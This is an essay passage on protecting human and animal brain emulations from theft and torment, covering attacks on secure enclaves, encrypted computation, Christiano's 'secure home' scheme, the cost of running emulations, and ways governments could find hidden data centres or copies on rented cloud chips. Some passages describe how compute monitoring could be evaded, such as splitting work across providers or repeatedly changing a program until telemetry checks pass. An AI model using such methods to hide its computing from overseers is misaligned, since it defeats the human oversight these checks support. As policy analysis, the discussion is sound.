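Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers and takes about three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000.

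In September 2026, *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, showed that $159 of parts could make a protected server keep using old data as if it were current. Commercial systems keep memory secret but don't check that it is current, which is a serious gap if the aim is to prevent rewinding. Two more attacks followed in November. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that both expose data in AMD's protected machines and that Mior also allows forged attestation.

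Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In practice, the customer has to trust whoever runs the building. That is awkward for emulations, because the host is one of the people they most need protection from.

Thieves could use the same attacks on machines they own. Suppose an owner's system sends the emulation's decryption key to any genuine Intel machine running approved software. A thief with a stolen snapshot could buy one such machine, extract its attestation key, and use it to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The owner's system would then send the decryption key to the unprotected machine, so compromising a single chip anywhere in the world would be enough to unlock the stolen copy.

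Chuang and colleagues describe a remedy: accept only machines in places known to be secure, or even only particular chips on a list. For emulations, a list of approved chips in guarded buildings would be much like supervised hosting. Owners would also need to be careful about the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can make a customer check a genuine server and then send the data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

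### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption doesn't depend on the chip. As a toy example, suppose an owner wants a host to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. The owner hides them by adding the secret numbers 520 and 817, and sends 523 and 821. The host adds these and returns 1,344. The owner subtracts 1,337, the sum of the two secrets, and gets 7. Real schemes are far more secure and can multiply as well as add, which is enough to approximate almost any calculation.

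They are also very slow. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran a text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through a language model under encryption, which took 366 seconds on one H100 chip. The same chip would probably need about a hundredth of a second without encryption, so the slowdown is very roughly 40,000 times. *Cachemir* (2026) describes a system that needs 1.61 minutes to produce each token with the same model.

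An emulation also has to feed each state of the brain into the next. Encrypted calculations build up errors, which the computer has to clear with a slow operation called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept a whole loop encrypted, feeding each token back into the model while the user stayed offline. Each token took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before they optimized the process, on a model less than a sixtieth the size of the one Fan and colleagues used.

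Even these figures understate how slow the method would be for an emulation. Fan and colleagues encrypted the user's text but left the model's weights readable by the server. An emulation's closest equivalent to the weights is its wiring and the strength of each synapse, which hold the person's memories and character. Those would have to be encrypted too, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

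Homomorphic encryption also hides a mind without controlling what the host does to it. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows its instructions. A host that disobeyed and knew which encrypted numbers carried signals from the skin could increase those numbers and presumably cause pain. It could also save an encrypted state and rerun it as often as it liked. But it couldn't read the results without the key, so it would have no secrets or experimental data to sell. In the earlier model, that removes most of the financial part of *b*, the gain from abuse.

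### Programs that nobody can read

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal its answers and nothing else. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts how Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Cryptographers settled for a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, such as one that computes (*x* + 1)² and one that computes *x*² + 2*x* + 1, nobody can tell which of them was obfuscated. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that this kind of obfuscation still hides as much as any efficient method could. Cryptographers can use it to put a secret key inside a program that anyone may run.

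Nobody has measured the slowdown for anything like an emulation, because nobody can obfuscate a program that large. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) described fairly simple calculations that took multiple days. In one early line of work, the size of the obfuscated program grew with roughly the 11th power of the original's size, so doubling the original made the result about 1,900 times bigger. Researchers later reduced this to the fifth power, so that doubling the original made the result 32 times bigger. In special cases, they got the obfuscated program to grow only slightly faster than the original.

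Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, still call the technique "far from practical". They estimate that they have made one step at least 2¹¹⁸ (a 36-digit number) times faster. That step now takes a negligible part of the running time, but the time for the other steps remains. PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, lists programs with inputs of at least 64 bits (eight letters of ordinary text) among its aims for 2026 in its roadmap, *Machina iO*.

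### Christiano's secure home

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, combined these techniques in the essay *Secure homes for digital people*. He wanted an emulation to keep control of its surroundings and be safe from unauthorized copying and rewinding, even if an enemy had its code.

The scheme starts by giving the emulation a virtual home. The emulation controls everything in it, chooses which messages from outside to hear and how to hear them, and can pause itself for as long as it likes. It may visit virtual worlds that others run, but it can always return home. The programmer then obfuscates the emulation and the home together as one program, distributes the result, and tries to destroy every unprotected copy.

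The programmer must obfuscate the mind and its home together. If the programmer obfuscated only the mind, a host could still connect it to any sensations. When the home is also inside the sealed program, everything the host sends has to pass through software the emulation controls.

An emulation runs for years, whereas obfuscation applies to a single calculation with a fixed length. Christiano's solution is to obfuscate only a controller that advances the emulation by one step. Write *C* for the rule that turns the present state *S*[*t*] and an input into the next state and an output:

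(*S*[*t*+1], output[*t*]) = *C*(*S*[*t*], input[*t*]).

The host stores only an encrypted and signed version of the state, *S*′[*t*]. The controller contains the secret key. Each time the host gives it *S*′[*t*] and an input, the controller does the following:

1. It checks the signature on *S*′[*t*], so the host can't substitute a state of its own.
2. It decrypts *S*′[*t*] to get *S*[*t*].
3. It applies *C* to get the next state and the output.
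4. It encrypts and signs the next state.
5. It gives the host the new encrypted state and the output.

The host never sees the emulation's thoughts, and changing even one digit of the stored state invalidates the signature. But the host can still keep an old *S*′[*t*] and run it again with a different input, because the old signature remains valid.

To prevent this, Christiano adds a small tamper-resistant chip that holds its own key and a counter. The chip signs each input together with the counter's current value, then raises the counter by one. The controller accepts an input only if it carries the chip's signature and the correct counter value.

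### One step and a refused rewind

Suppose an emulated translator has reached step 1,000, and a client asks her to translate a page. The host sends the request to the chip, which signs it with the number 1,000 and advances its counter to 1,001. The host then gives the controller the signed request and the encrypted state. The controller confirms that the state is genuine and that both the state and the signature are for step 1,000. It then runs the step, returns the translation, and produces an encrypted state for step 1,001.

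The host has kept the state from step 1,000 and now wants to use it to try a thousand different lies on her, until one gets her to reveal a client's secret. It sends the first lie to the chip, which signs it with the number 1,001. The old state needs an input numbered 1,000, so the controller stops. The only input with that number is the request to translate the page. If the host sends that again, it gets the same translation and learns nothing new.

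The counter prevents a host from trying new inputs on an old state, but not from repeating a step exactly, and the translator would live through the step again. If a past session was painful, a host that had saved the states and signed inputs could replay the pain as often as it liked.

To make a lawful copy, the translator would need the public key of a second chip. Ideally the manufacturer would sign the key of every chip it made, since otherwise a host could write software that imitated a chip and reset the counter whenever it liked. Everyone would therefore have to trust the manufacturer, and TEE.fail shows that such keys can leak. However, Christiano's chip has a much simpler task than a trusted server. It only has to keep one key and a counter, and it could store both internally, away from the server memory that DDRop interferes with.

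A trusted third party could keep the counter instead, but every new input would require a message to that party and a reply. If the regulator kept the counter, it would also know how many protected copies were running and which ones had stopped.

Christiano also describes a version with simpler devices, each of which holds two secrets and will reveal either one but never both. At each step, the controller already has a list of 100 devices that the host must use. Along with the input, the host must name 100 new devices for the next step. The controller converts the input and the new devices' serial numbers into a string of 100 ones and zeros, which determines which secret the host must get from each device on the existing list. With three devices and the string 011, for example, the host takes the "0" secret from the first device and the "1" secret from the other two. If it rewinds and tries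 an input that gives 001, it needs the "0" secret from the second device, but that device has already revealed its "1" secret.

The translator would use up 8.64 million devices a day if she received a new input every second. The string should also be longer than 100 digits, because somebody with fast computers could find two inputs that give the same string after roughly 2⁵⁰ attempts.

A third version replaces the devices with a small quantum computer, which would hold a secret that nobody outside could copy. Christiano thinks this is at least 85% likely to work, but says it needs new ideas. This version would fail against an attacker with a quantum computer big enough to run the whole home.

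### What the protection would cost

When Christiano wrote the essay, he estimated that obfuscating a program slowed it by a factor of something like 10¹⁰ (ten billion), and he didn't expect research to make obfuscation efficient enough for a whole person. He suggested obfuscating only the controller and running the brain under homomorphic encryption, which he guessed would eventually slow it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The controller might also check work done elsewhere instead of repeating it. He wouldn't have been surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of two, but he also thought 10 or 10,000 quite plausible. These are guesses, and their wide range mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the eventual slowdown.

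The table shows how different slowdowns would change the yearly cost of running an emulation, assuming that cost rises in proportion to the computing. It starts from Hanson's figure of $10 a year without protection.

| Slowdown | Time to live through one day | Cost of one year of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 (trusted hardware, worst well-configured case) | 27 hours | $11.30 |
| 2 | 2 days | $20 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | $10,000 |
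| 10,000 | 27 years | $100,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 27 million years | $100 billion |

If a copy costs $10 a year to run and its work is worth $100, protection could slow it down by up to 10 times before it ran at a loss. If its work is worth only $12, even trusted hardware would take most of its $2 margin, and running at half speed would make it unprofitable. Low wages, Hanson's remedy for theft, would therefore make protection harder to afford. Competing hosts would probably omit protection unless their licences required it.

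Protecting a finance minister's emulation might be worth $100,000 a year. A sanctuary with ten emulated mice, which earn nothing, would need either protection that slows them very little or a subsidy.

### What a secure home would leave open

The scheme protects only copies made from the obfuscated emulation. A snapshot taken before the programmer obfuscated it would remain unprotected, as would the original brain scan, unless the laboratory had deleted them. The best time to install the protection would be when the emulation first runs, but that is also when protection is likely to be most expensive.

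The cryptography might fail because of a mistaken assumption, a careless programmer or, as Christiano puts it, "really giant computers". A thief could store a protected emulation for 50 years and open it when somebody found a flaw. The emulation would be just as able to suffer then, whereas bank details that old are usually worthless.

A host can also delete a protected emulation or refuse to run it. The counter makes this worse, because backups no longer help much. To restore the translator from last month's backup, her friends would need every signed input she had received since then, which a hostile host would be unlikely to provide. If the chip broke, she could never receive a new input again. The designers could let a group of trusted people authorize a restart, but then a thief could try to deceive or bribe the group.

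An attacker might also persuade the emulation to give up its own code, especially if there were no trusted hardware and the attacker could rewind the emulation after every failure. Christiano suggests that a person might choose to live without any ability to inspect their own code. Withdrawing into the home offers little comfort if the host controls all the messages. Readers of the essay objected that this would be solitary confinement, and that the only alternative would be to pause.

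This assumes that the emulation, or somebody on its side, designs the home. An abusive owner could use the same methods to seal an emulation inside a torture chamber. Inspectors with full access to the computer would see only encrypted states and couldn't change anything inside. They could turn the computer off, if they knew what it was running. A law that encouraged secure homes would therefore need somebody to approve each home before the programmer sealed it.

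Emulated animals would depend on that approval even more. A mouse can't choose its messages or decide to pause, so somebody would have to build in rules for it, such as a limit on pain signals and an automatic pause if they stayed high. These rules might protect the mouse well, since no later owner could remove them, but it would also be stuck with any mistakes in them.

### Checking the software by machine

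Christiano also worried about faults in the home's software. An attacker could send it trillions of malicious inputs to find one that made it leak the emulation's code. He thought such an attack would be fatal with modern engineering unless the home was extremely simple.

Formal verification is one defence against such faults. Developers write down exactly what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program complies. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, but a proof can cover every possible input. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists cryptographic flaws and login bypasses among the faults that formal verification can help prevent.

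Such proofs have been slow and expensive to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a verified program for translating C code into machine code, as one of the first big successes. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, more advanced AI could make specifications and proofs cheaper to write, but large projects may stay out of reach for some time.

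A virtual home could be small, and its designers could write it with a security proof in mind. They would still have to define exactly what it means for a home never to leak its occupant, which is harder than ruling out crashes. Even so, Christiano thought a secure home would probably be easier to write than fast enough cryptography.

A proof holds only if its assumptions are true, though, and one of them is usually that the hardware behaves as its manual describes. Battering RAM and DDRop break that assumption, so even a perfectly verified program would not stop them. No specification can rule out persuasion, either. Verification would help most against remote hackers, which makes it valuable in the contest between attackers and defenders that Eckersley and Sandberg describe, but it would do little against a host who can physically tamper with the hardware.

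### Trust and physical control

Christiano didn't expect secure homes to matter much. In the discussion of his essay, he called the scheme a fun cryptography problem and said that mechanisms "based on trust and physical control" would very likely solve the security problem instead. He thought the slowdown would be impractical for most digital minds, even with mature technology. His first choice was for people to keep physical control of the computers they run on.

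The measurements from 2025 and 2026 support him. Homomorphic encryption still makes an AI model run tens of thousands of times slower, and obfuscation can't handle programs nearly as large as an AI model. Trusted hardware is the only one of the three that is practical for a host today, and it works well only when somebody reliable guards the building.

A human emulation might one day own its computer, or rent space in a building run by people it trusts. An emulated mouse can't do either, so a regulator would have to choose its host. In that choice, how much the host could gain from abuse matters less than whether it can keep an underpaid technician with $159 of parts away from the machines.

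## What it takes to run a stolen copy, and whether it would be found

A stolen snapshot does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer big enough to hold the emulation. To run a human emulation, a thief would currently need a data centre, which is expensive and hard to hide, though one cheap chip might almost be enough for an emulated fly.

### The cost of running a human emulation

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, with a central estimate of 20,000. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or about $175 million to $700 million a year. The author wrote the main text with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, but the appendices, which contain the detailed calculation, are less polished and mostly Claude's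 work.

The number of chips depends mainly on memory. The memo assumes 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, which change with experience so that the emulation can learn. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would take 400,000 to a million chips. The memo assumes that the software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, so about 5,000 chips could do the calculating, but they couldn't hold the emulation's 3.5 petabytes (3,500 terabytes) of data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the data would fill about 44,000 of them, which the memo rounds to 40,000. The lower estimates assume that researchers could leave out the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation.

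The true range is much wider. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The memo divides each neuron into five compartments, but a faithful model might need hundreds.

In the earlier examples, a copy cost $10 a year to run. The memo's central figure is $350 million a year, and at that cost no ordinary job would make a stolen copy profitable. By the memo's calculation, an hour of an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a senior professional at $200 an hour.

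A spy might need the copy for only a day, though. Questioning a finance minister's emulation for 24 hours would cost about $960,000, which a hostile government could easily afford. The same chips could probably run the emulation at up to five times normal speed, so the day could include up to five days of questioning.

A poorer thief couldn't get far by using fewer chips and waiting longer. The memo's figures imply at least 10 petabytes of memory traffic for each emulated second, so a server that kept the emulation on disks and read them at 100 gigabytes a second would take more than a day to simulate one.

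### Flies and mice

Small brains need far less hardware. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran a model built from the new map of the male fruit fly on one low-cost programmable chip. The chip took about 87 milliseconds on average to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity, slightly faster than real time, though some very bright test images slowed it to just below real time. Earlier researchers needed 12 of Intel's specialized Loihi 2 chips for a somewhat smaller fly model, and ordinary processors ran that model 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time.

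Ye saved memory by compressing the state of each neuron from 41 bits to 24, and by storing one record for each signal a neuron sent instead of one for every connection the signal would travel along. A single neuron can have 11,200 connections. He has published the code.

Like the earlier fly models, Ye's isn't a true emulation. Its connections never change, and he tested it on recognizing handwritten digits, which flies don't do. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even a more detailed fly model would fit on one modern graphics chip, and that a mouse model would need only a small cluster.

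The human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, so dividing the memo's 20,000 chips by 2,400 suggests that a mouse emulation needs about eight. One standard server holds that many and rents for $16 an hour. This estimate is crude, because synapses may not be equally dense in the two brains. But even at ten times that cost, a drug company could easily afford to run a stolen mouse emulation, and a cruel person could afford to run one for an evening. Computing costs therefore give the least protection to emulated animals, the group that the ownership rule suits best.

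### Finding a hidden data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how governments could find hidden AI chips to enforce a treaty on AI. Human emulations would probably run on the same chips, so most of the methods would apply to them too.

A register of chips would be the first step. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they use. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Tracking chips suits emulations well because they need so much of that memory.

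Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as good as an H100 and one group held them all, that group could run 25 to 100 human emulations at once.

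Satellite images can help find the buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images missed four sites, all under 10 megawatts. The cooling equipment at a 1-megawatt site looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

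Electricity records also make large sites easier to find than small ones. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most businesses, and there are probably no more than about 1,300 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts. But millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much power as a 100-chip site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit places with unusually high power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, and checking building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. Staff might also report a secret site, though a small site has fewer people who could report it.

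Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites nobody has tried to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s. That is also the memo's lowest estimate of what it takes to run one human emulation, so a criminal gang that built its own site to run one would probably attract attention today. A state might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a government could generate the power secretly, since some aircraft carriers already have reactors big enough.

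### How long size will give a copy away

The same report estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 20,000 would draw about 26 megawatts. It also estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as they did the year before. The table shows what would happen if an emulation's power needs fell at that rate.

| Years from now | Power for one human emulation | What a site that size looks like |
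|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 megawatts | A data centre with large cooling towers |
| 5 | 2.5 megawatts | A building with cooling like a hospital's |
| 10 | 240 kilowatts | Two or three shipping containers |
| 20 | 2 kilowatts | A machine that uses as much power as a kettle |

Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest. If this trend continues, the barrier would be gone by then.

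The trend may be too optimistic for emulations, because memory improves more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues find that between 2004 and the mid-2020s, the processing power of leading supercomputers grew about 42,400-fold, but their memory only 540-fold. If an emulation's power needs fell by a factor of 540 in 20 years, it would still draw 48 kilowatts, which is too much for most homes but normal for a small business.

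Money might remain a barrier for longer. If the cost also fell by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would take about 11 years for an hour of an emulation's work to cost as little as an hour of a professional's, at $200. The cost would have to halve about 25 times to fall from $350 million a year to $10 a year, which would take about 50 years at one halving every two years.

AI companies often train a small model to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, and somebody might do the same with an emulation to run it with less computing. The memo cites an estimate that the brain's cognitive work needs about a thousandth of the computing that a biological simulation does. But a network that copied only the person's behaviour would be simulating them and might feel nothing. The original emulation would be in more danger, because someone might have to run it through years of experience to produce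 the training data.

### Copies on rented machines

A thief could rent chips from a cloud company instead of building a data centre. Twenty thousand chips inside the company's much larger site would look like any other customer's, so the authorities would depend on the company to report the rental.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) warns that cloud companies may struggle to police AI training because customers may disguise their work, or split it among several companies to stay below a reporting limit. An emulation would be harder to split, because at normal speed its chips have to exchange signals every ten-thousandth of a second, and light travels only about 20 kilometres through a cable in that time. A thief could spread the copy over a wider area by running it slowly, but would have to pay rent on the chips for longer.

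An emulation might also be easy to recognize, because it would send a constant stream of tiny messages between chips and make little use of the circuits that do most AI calculations. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that checks based on general patterns cause false alarms and miss some violations. Someone who can see the results of these checks could keep changing a program until it passes.

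Even a perfect check of this kind couldn't distinguish a stolen emulation from a lawful one, so the company would have to compare each emulation with a list of licences. If the law allowed emulations only with supervised hosts, any emulation found elsewhere would be illegal, which would make the check much simpler. It still wouldn't catch a host who ran two copies and reported only one.

### Telling what a program does

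Inspectors looking for a human emulation that needs 20,000 chips could ignore everything smaller than a large building. Hanson worried on Overcoming Bias that the authorities might have to inspect every possible computer, but he was assuming emulations that cost $10 a year. He is already nearly right about fly emulations, and he will be right about human ones if costs fall far enough.

Inspectors would then have to work out what each computer was doing. Commenters on his argument objected that this is mathematically impossible in general. A perfect detector would be able to tell whether any given program would ever run an emulation. If someone changed a program *P* so that it started an emulation when it finished, the detector would reveal whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

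Inspection could still be useful. The police need to know what a computer is running now, not what it might ever run, and a detector that recognized the common emulation programs would catch careless owners. A government could also ban any large program that its owner couldn't explain, but then people with unusual software would have to prove their innocence.

Some kinds of encryption are a more practical obstacle to finding a stolen copy. Homomorphic encryption would hide an emulation completely, but it has been measured to slow an AI model by about 40,000 times. With that slowdown, a human emulation running at normal speed would need 800 million H100s. The memo's forecast for the whole world is the equivalent of about 40 million by the end of 2026. Trying to hide a human copy this way would make it far easier to find. Trusted hardware is much more useful to a thief, because it slows the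 copy only a little and can hide it from the cloud company.

### What inspection would cost everybody else

Searching private computers would expose messages, medical records and business secrets, nearly all belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a government scans 100 million home computers, of which 100 are running a stolen emulation. If the scan catches 99% of the stolen copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other computers, the police would get 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, and would have to search about a thousand homes for each copy they found.

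Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that reports crimes and keeps no other information. This would reduce the loss of privacy, but the inspector would still need access to every computer, including those that hold lawful emulations. A hacker who took over the inspection system could use it to find and copy those emulations, so inspections might lead to many more thefts.

People on internet forums have proposed several ways to prevent the torment of digital minds on private computers. Most would require far more of the state than ordinary policing does.

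| Proposal | What the state would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it like other computer crime | Investigate suspects and seize their machines, while accepting that some abuse will continue | The victim usually can't call the police |
| Put suffering-detectors in every new computer | Control the design of all computers sold and replace the old ones | Nobody knows how to detect suffering in a program |
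| Form an association whose members accept surprise inspections and shun everyone else | Use force, or let the association use it, to stop outsiders from running emulations | Most people would refuse random searches |
| Let one AI system oversee all computing | Give it access to every machine | Nobody could correct it if it went wrong |
| Change human nature to remove cruelty | Alter people who refuse | Sadists wouldn't volunteer, and others would fear becoming easy victims |

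The association's plan to use violence against outsiders would effectively make it a government, even though it sounds voluntary. A critic compared it to a club against domestic abuse that searched its members' homes at random. Police usually need some reason to suspect a person before searching, and they would seldom have one in cases involving emulations.

Policing stolen copies like other crime is the only proposal that a free country could adopt without giving the state frightening new powers. It would probably work best against people who sell copies, because they have to find customers. Another contributor suggested working out the details of enforcement before society settles into arrangements that are hard to change, and combining the monitoring with efforts to prevent biological attacks. Combining them would save money but also give one agency even more access to private life.

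### Rival countries and copied inspectors

Strict enforcement in one country might only move the copies elsewhere. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives two reasons other countries might welcome them. He expected the rewards for piracy to be "unprecedently great", because emulation labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does now. He also thought an economy run by emulations might double every few weeks.

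At that speed, small differences in regulation would have very large effects. If one country's economy doubled every month and another's every two months, the first would grow 4,096-fold in a year and the second 64-fold. The stricter country might then drop its rules, or become too weak to resist the looser one. An ownership rule could put a country in this position by excluding the firms that would use emulations most.

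This pressure depends on emulations being cheap and productive. At the memo's prices they would slow an economy down, and if AI can do the same work for less, a country would lose little by restricting emulations. But a country can become a haven for stolen copies just by refusing to let inspectors in, even if it gains nothing economically.

Shulman thought emulations could solve the problem of inspection. A government could test one emulation thoroughly, save it in a trustworthy state, and make as many copies as it needed, perhaps one for every resident. It would soon replace each copy with a fresh one, before the copy's loyalties could change. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims.

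Countries that distrusted one another could form joint inspection teams, with copies from each side running inside a program whose code everybody could read. The messages they sent would be short and public, so that inspectors couldn't hide codes in them but any inspector could still alert the world to a violation. Regularly returning the inspectors to their saved states would erase any secrets they had seen. A country could then let them search everywhere without giving its rivals military information.

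Shulman saw that the same inspectors could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Copies restarted every day from the same loyal state would not change sides or grow tired of cruelty, as a dictator's human police may. The inspectors might also be victims of abuse, unless they freely accepted short lives of police work.

At first, there would also be too few chips to run many inspectors. At 20,000 chips each, the world's 40 million H100s could run only 2,000 inspectors, even if they did nothing else. An inspector for every resident would become possible only once emulations needed so little hardware that they could be hidden almost anywhere. A thief who stole an inspector's snapshot could also rewind it repeatedly to practise deceiving it, until he found a lie that worked on every copy.

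Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values usually hold small groups together much better than large ones. Minds that do different jobs learn different things, and their values may change. Finding and removing those differences could be expensive, while replacing everybody with copies of one mind would lose specialized skills and innovation. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of what Shulman wanted at much lower cost.

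His objections are strong against the idea that one superorganism would run the world, but they matter less for a team of inspectors, who would all do the same job for a short time and wouldn't need to invent much. Hanson also accepts that emulations would need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other emulations. But a court could enforce those rights only after somebody found the stolen copies.

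## Protections that do not depend on who the owner is

Restricting who may own emulations does not protect a copy once it has been stolen. A safeguard attached to the emulation itself, such as a guardian or a right to sue, might still apply to a copy on a thief's computer. But most people who have proposed such safeguards were thinking of lawfully held emulations, and some of their proposals don't work when nobody knows where the copy is.

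### Protectors who compete for customers

Chomanski thinks several competing protectors would serve emulations better than one central authority. Since he trusts regulators no more than scientists, he looks for an arrangement in which selfish people would earn money by protecting emulations.

He assumes that emulations can work and earn an income. They would spend some of that income on security, and firms would compete to provide it. An emulation that disliked its security firm could hire another. Firms would also have a reason to look for badly treated emulations, because each would be a potential customer. Countries could compete in the same way if emulations could choose their citizenship, since a country that treated them well would collect their taxes.

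Chomanski's evidence mostly concerns failures of central bodies, such as child protection services and research ethics boards. He also considers democratic control, under which citizens could challenge officials' decisions, but doubts that voters would bother to study how emulations were doing. This is a reasonable case against relying on one agency, but it isn't evidence that competition would work better, and he gives no example of a market that protects beings as dependent as emulations. He calls his proposals schematic and admits that he doesn't know how to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which countries narrow their definition of abuse to attract research.

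A stolen copy can't compare protectors and choose one, but a firm might still rescue it and hope for payment afterwards. On Hanson's figures, a copy would have at most $90 a year to spend after its running costs. If the rescue cost $5,000, the firm would need 56 years to get its money back. A raid that freed thousands of copies could be much more profitable, so firms might pursue large-scale pirates and ignore someone tormenting a single copy at home. If wages fell, as Hanson's remedy for theft requires, even large raids might be unprofitable.

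The scheme works better if someone other than the stolen copy pays. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could contract with a protection agency before being scanned. The contract could cover every copy, authorized or not, with the family or the lawful emulation paying the premiums, much like kidnap insurance.

### The case for a single authority

Bostrom and Shulman are closer to the central model, since they want society to govern all hardware that could house a digital mind. Theft strengthens their case because somebody has to search buildings, seize computers and deal with foreign police, which a private agency couldn't do without government powers. A single register would also make it easier to tell lawful copies from stolen ones than 20 private registers with gaps between them.

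More hosts also mean more places from which an emulation can be stolen. A right to move between hosts protects an emulation from a bad host but increases its exposure to theft. Bostrom and Shulman think that a move from one computer to another can count as survival and needn't be objectionable if the emulation agrees to it. But in such a move, the new host makes a copy and the old host is supposed to delete its own, which it could falsely claim to have done. If each former host had a 1% chance of secretly keeping a copy, the chance that at least one had done so would reach about 10% after ten moves.

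Having very few hosts is dangerous too. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses Hanson's suggestion that emulations might all live in a few giant cities, and points out that a few big bombs could then kill the entire population. A central authority with access to every emulation would be a very attractive target for hackers. If its officials became abusive, emulations would have nowhere else to go. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to share control of any AI police or army, and the same precaution would make sense for such an authority.

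Separating hosting from protection would remove much of the conflict. An emulation could live with one of a few well-guarded hosts and choose among many protectors. Protectors would talk to it in private, read the host's records and go to court for it, but never receive a copy of it. The government would keep the register and search for stolen copies. This arrangement would preserve most of the competition that Chomanski wants without giving thieves many more targets, although a thief or an abusive host could still bribe a protector.

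### What legal personhood would change

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which don't. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are objects wherever the law has settled the question. A human emulation would probably also start as an object.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. Natural persons, such as human beings, exist whether or not the law recognizes them. International law calls the recognition of natural persons "legal identity", which brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. Whether the law treated emulated minds as fictional or natural persons would matter a great deal to a stolen copy.

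| Legal status | Who could go to court for a stolen copy | What would probably happen once the police found it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Its owner or the state | The owner would get it back, and could delete it |
| Fictional person | The people who run the organization representing it | They would decide, within the organization's rules |
| Natural person | The copy, or somebody acting for it | It would go free, and would need a host |

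Only natural personhood would clearly make the copy a victim of the crime instead of stolen goods. But Alexander and colleagues would extend personhood only to AI systems that are "suitably individuated", and it is hard to say whether copies qualify. The United Nations defines legal identity by details such as name, sex, and place and date of birth, all of which ten thousand stolen copies of one mind would share. A register could add the time and place of each copying, but a thief wouldn't register anything, so courts would have to accept a copy as a person without papers, as they do with an unregistered child.

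Courts may be slow to extend habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner, to emulated minds. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes how the Nonhuman Rights Project sought writs of habeas corpus for two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, arguing that they were autonomous and self-aware. New York's courts refused. A human emulation could argue its own case, but a court can't serve a writ if nobody knows who is holding the emulation.

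In an action *in rem* (against a thing), a court can take control of property without knowing who owns it, as an American court did with 422 casks of wine in an 1828 case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares AI agents that have no owner to ships, which the authorities can arrest. A judge could likewise take custody of a copy found on a rented server before anyone had identified the thief, and the ruling would bind everyone with a claim to the copy. This treats a possible person as property, but it would work even if the law still classed emulations as objects.

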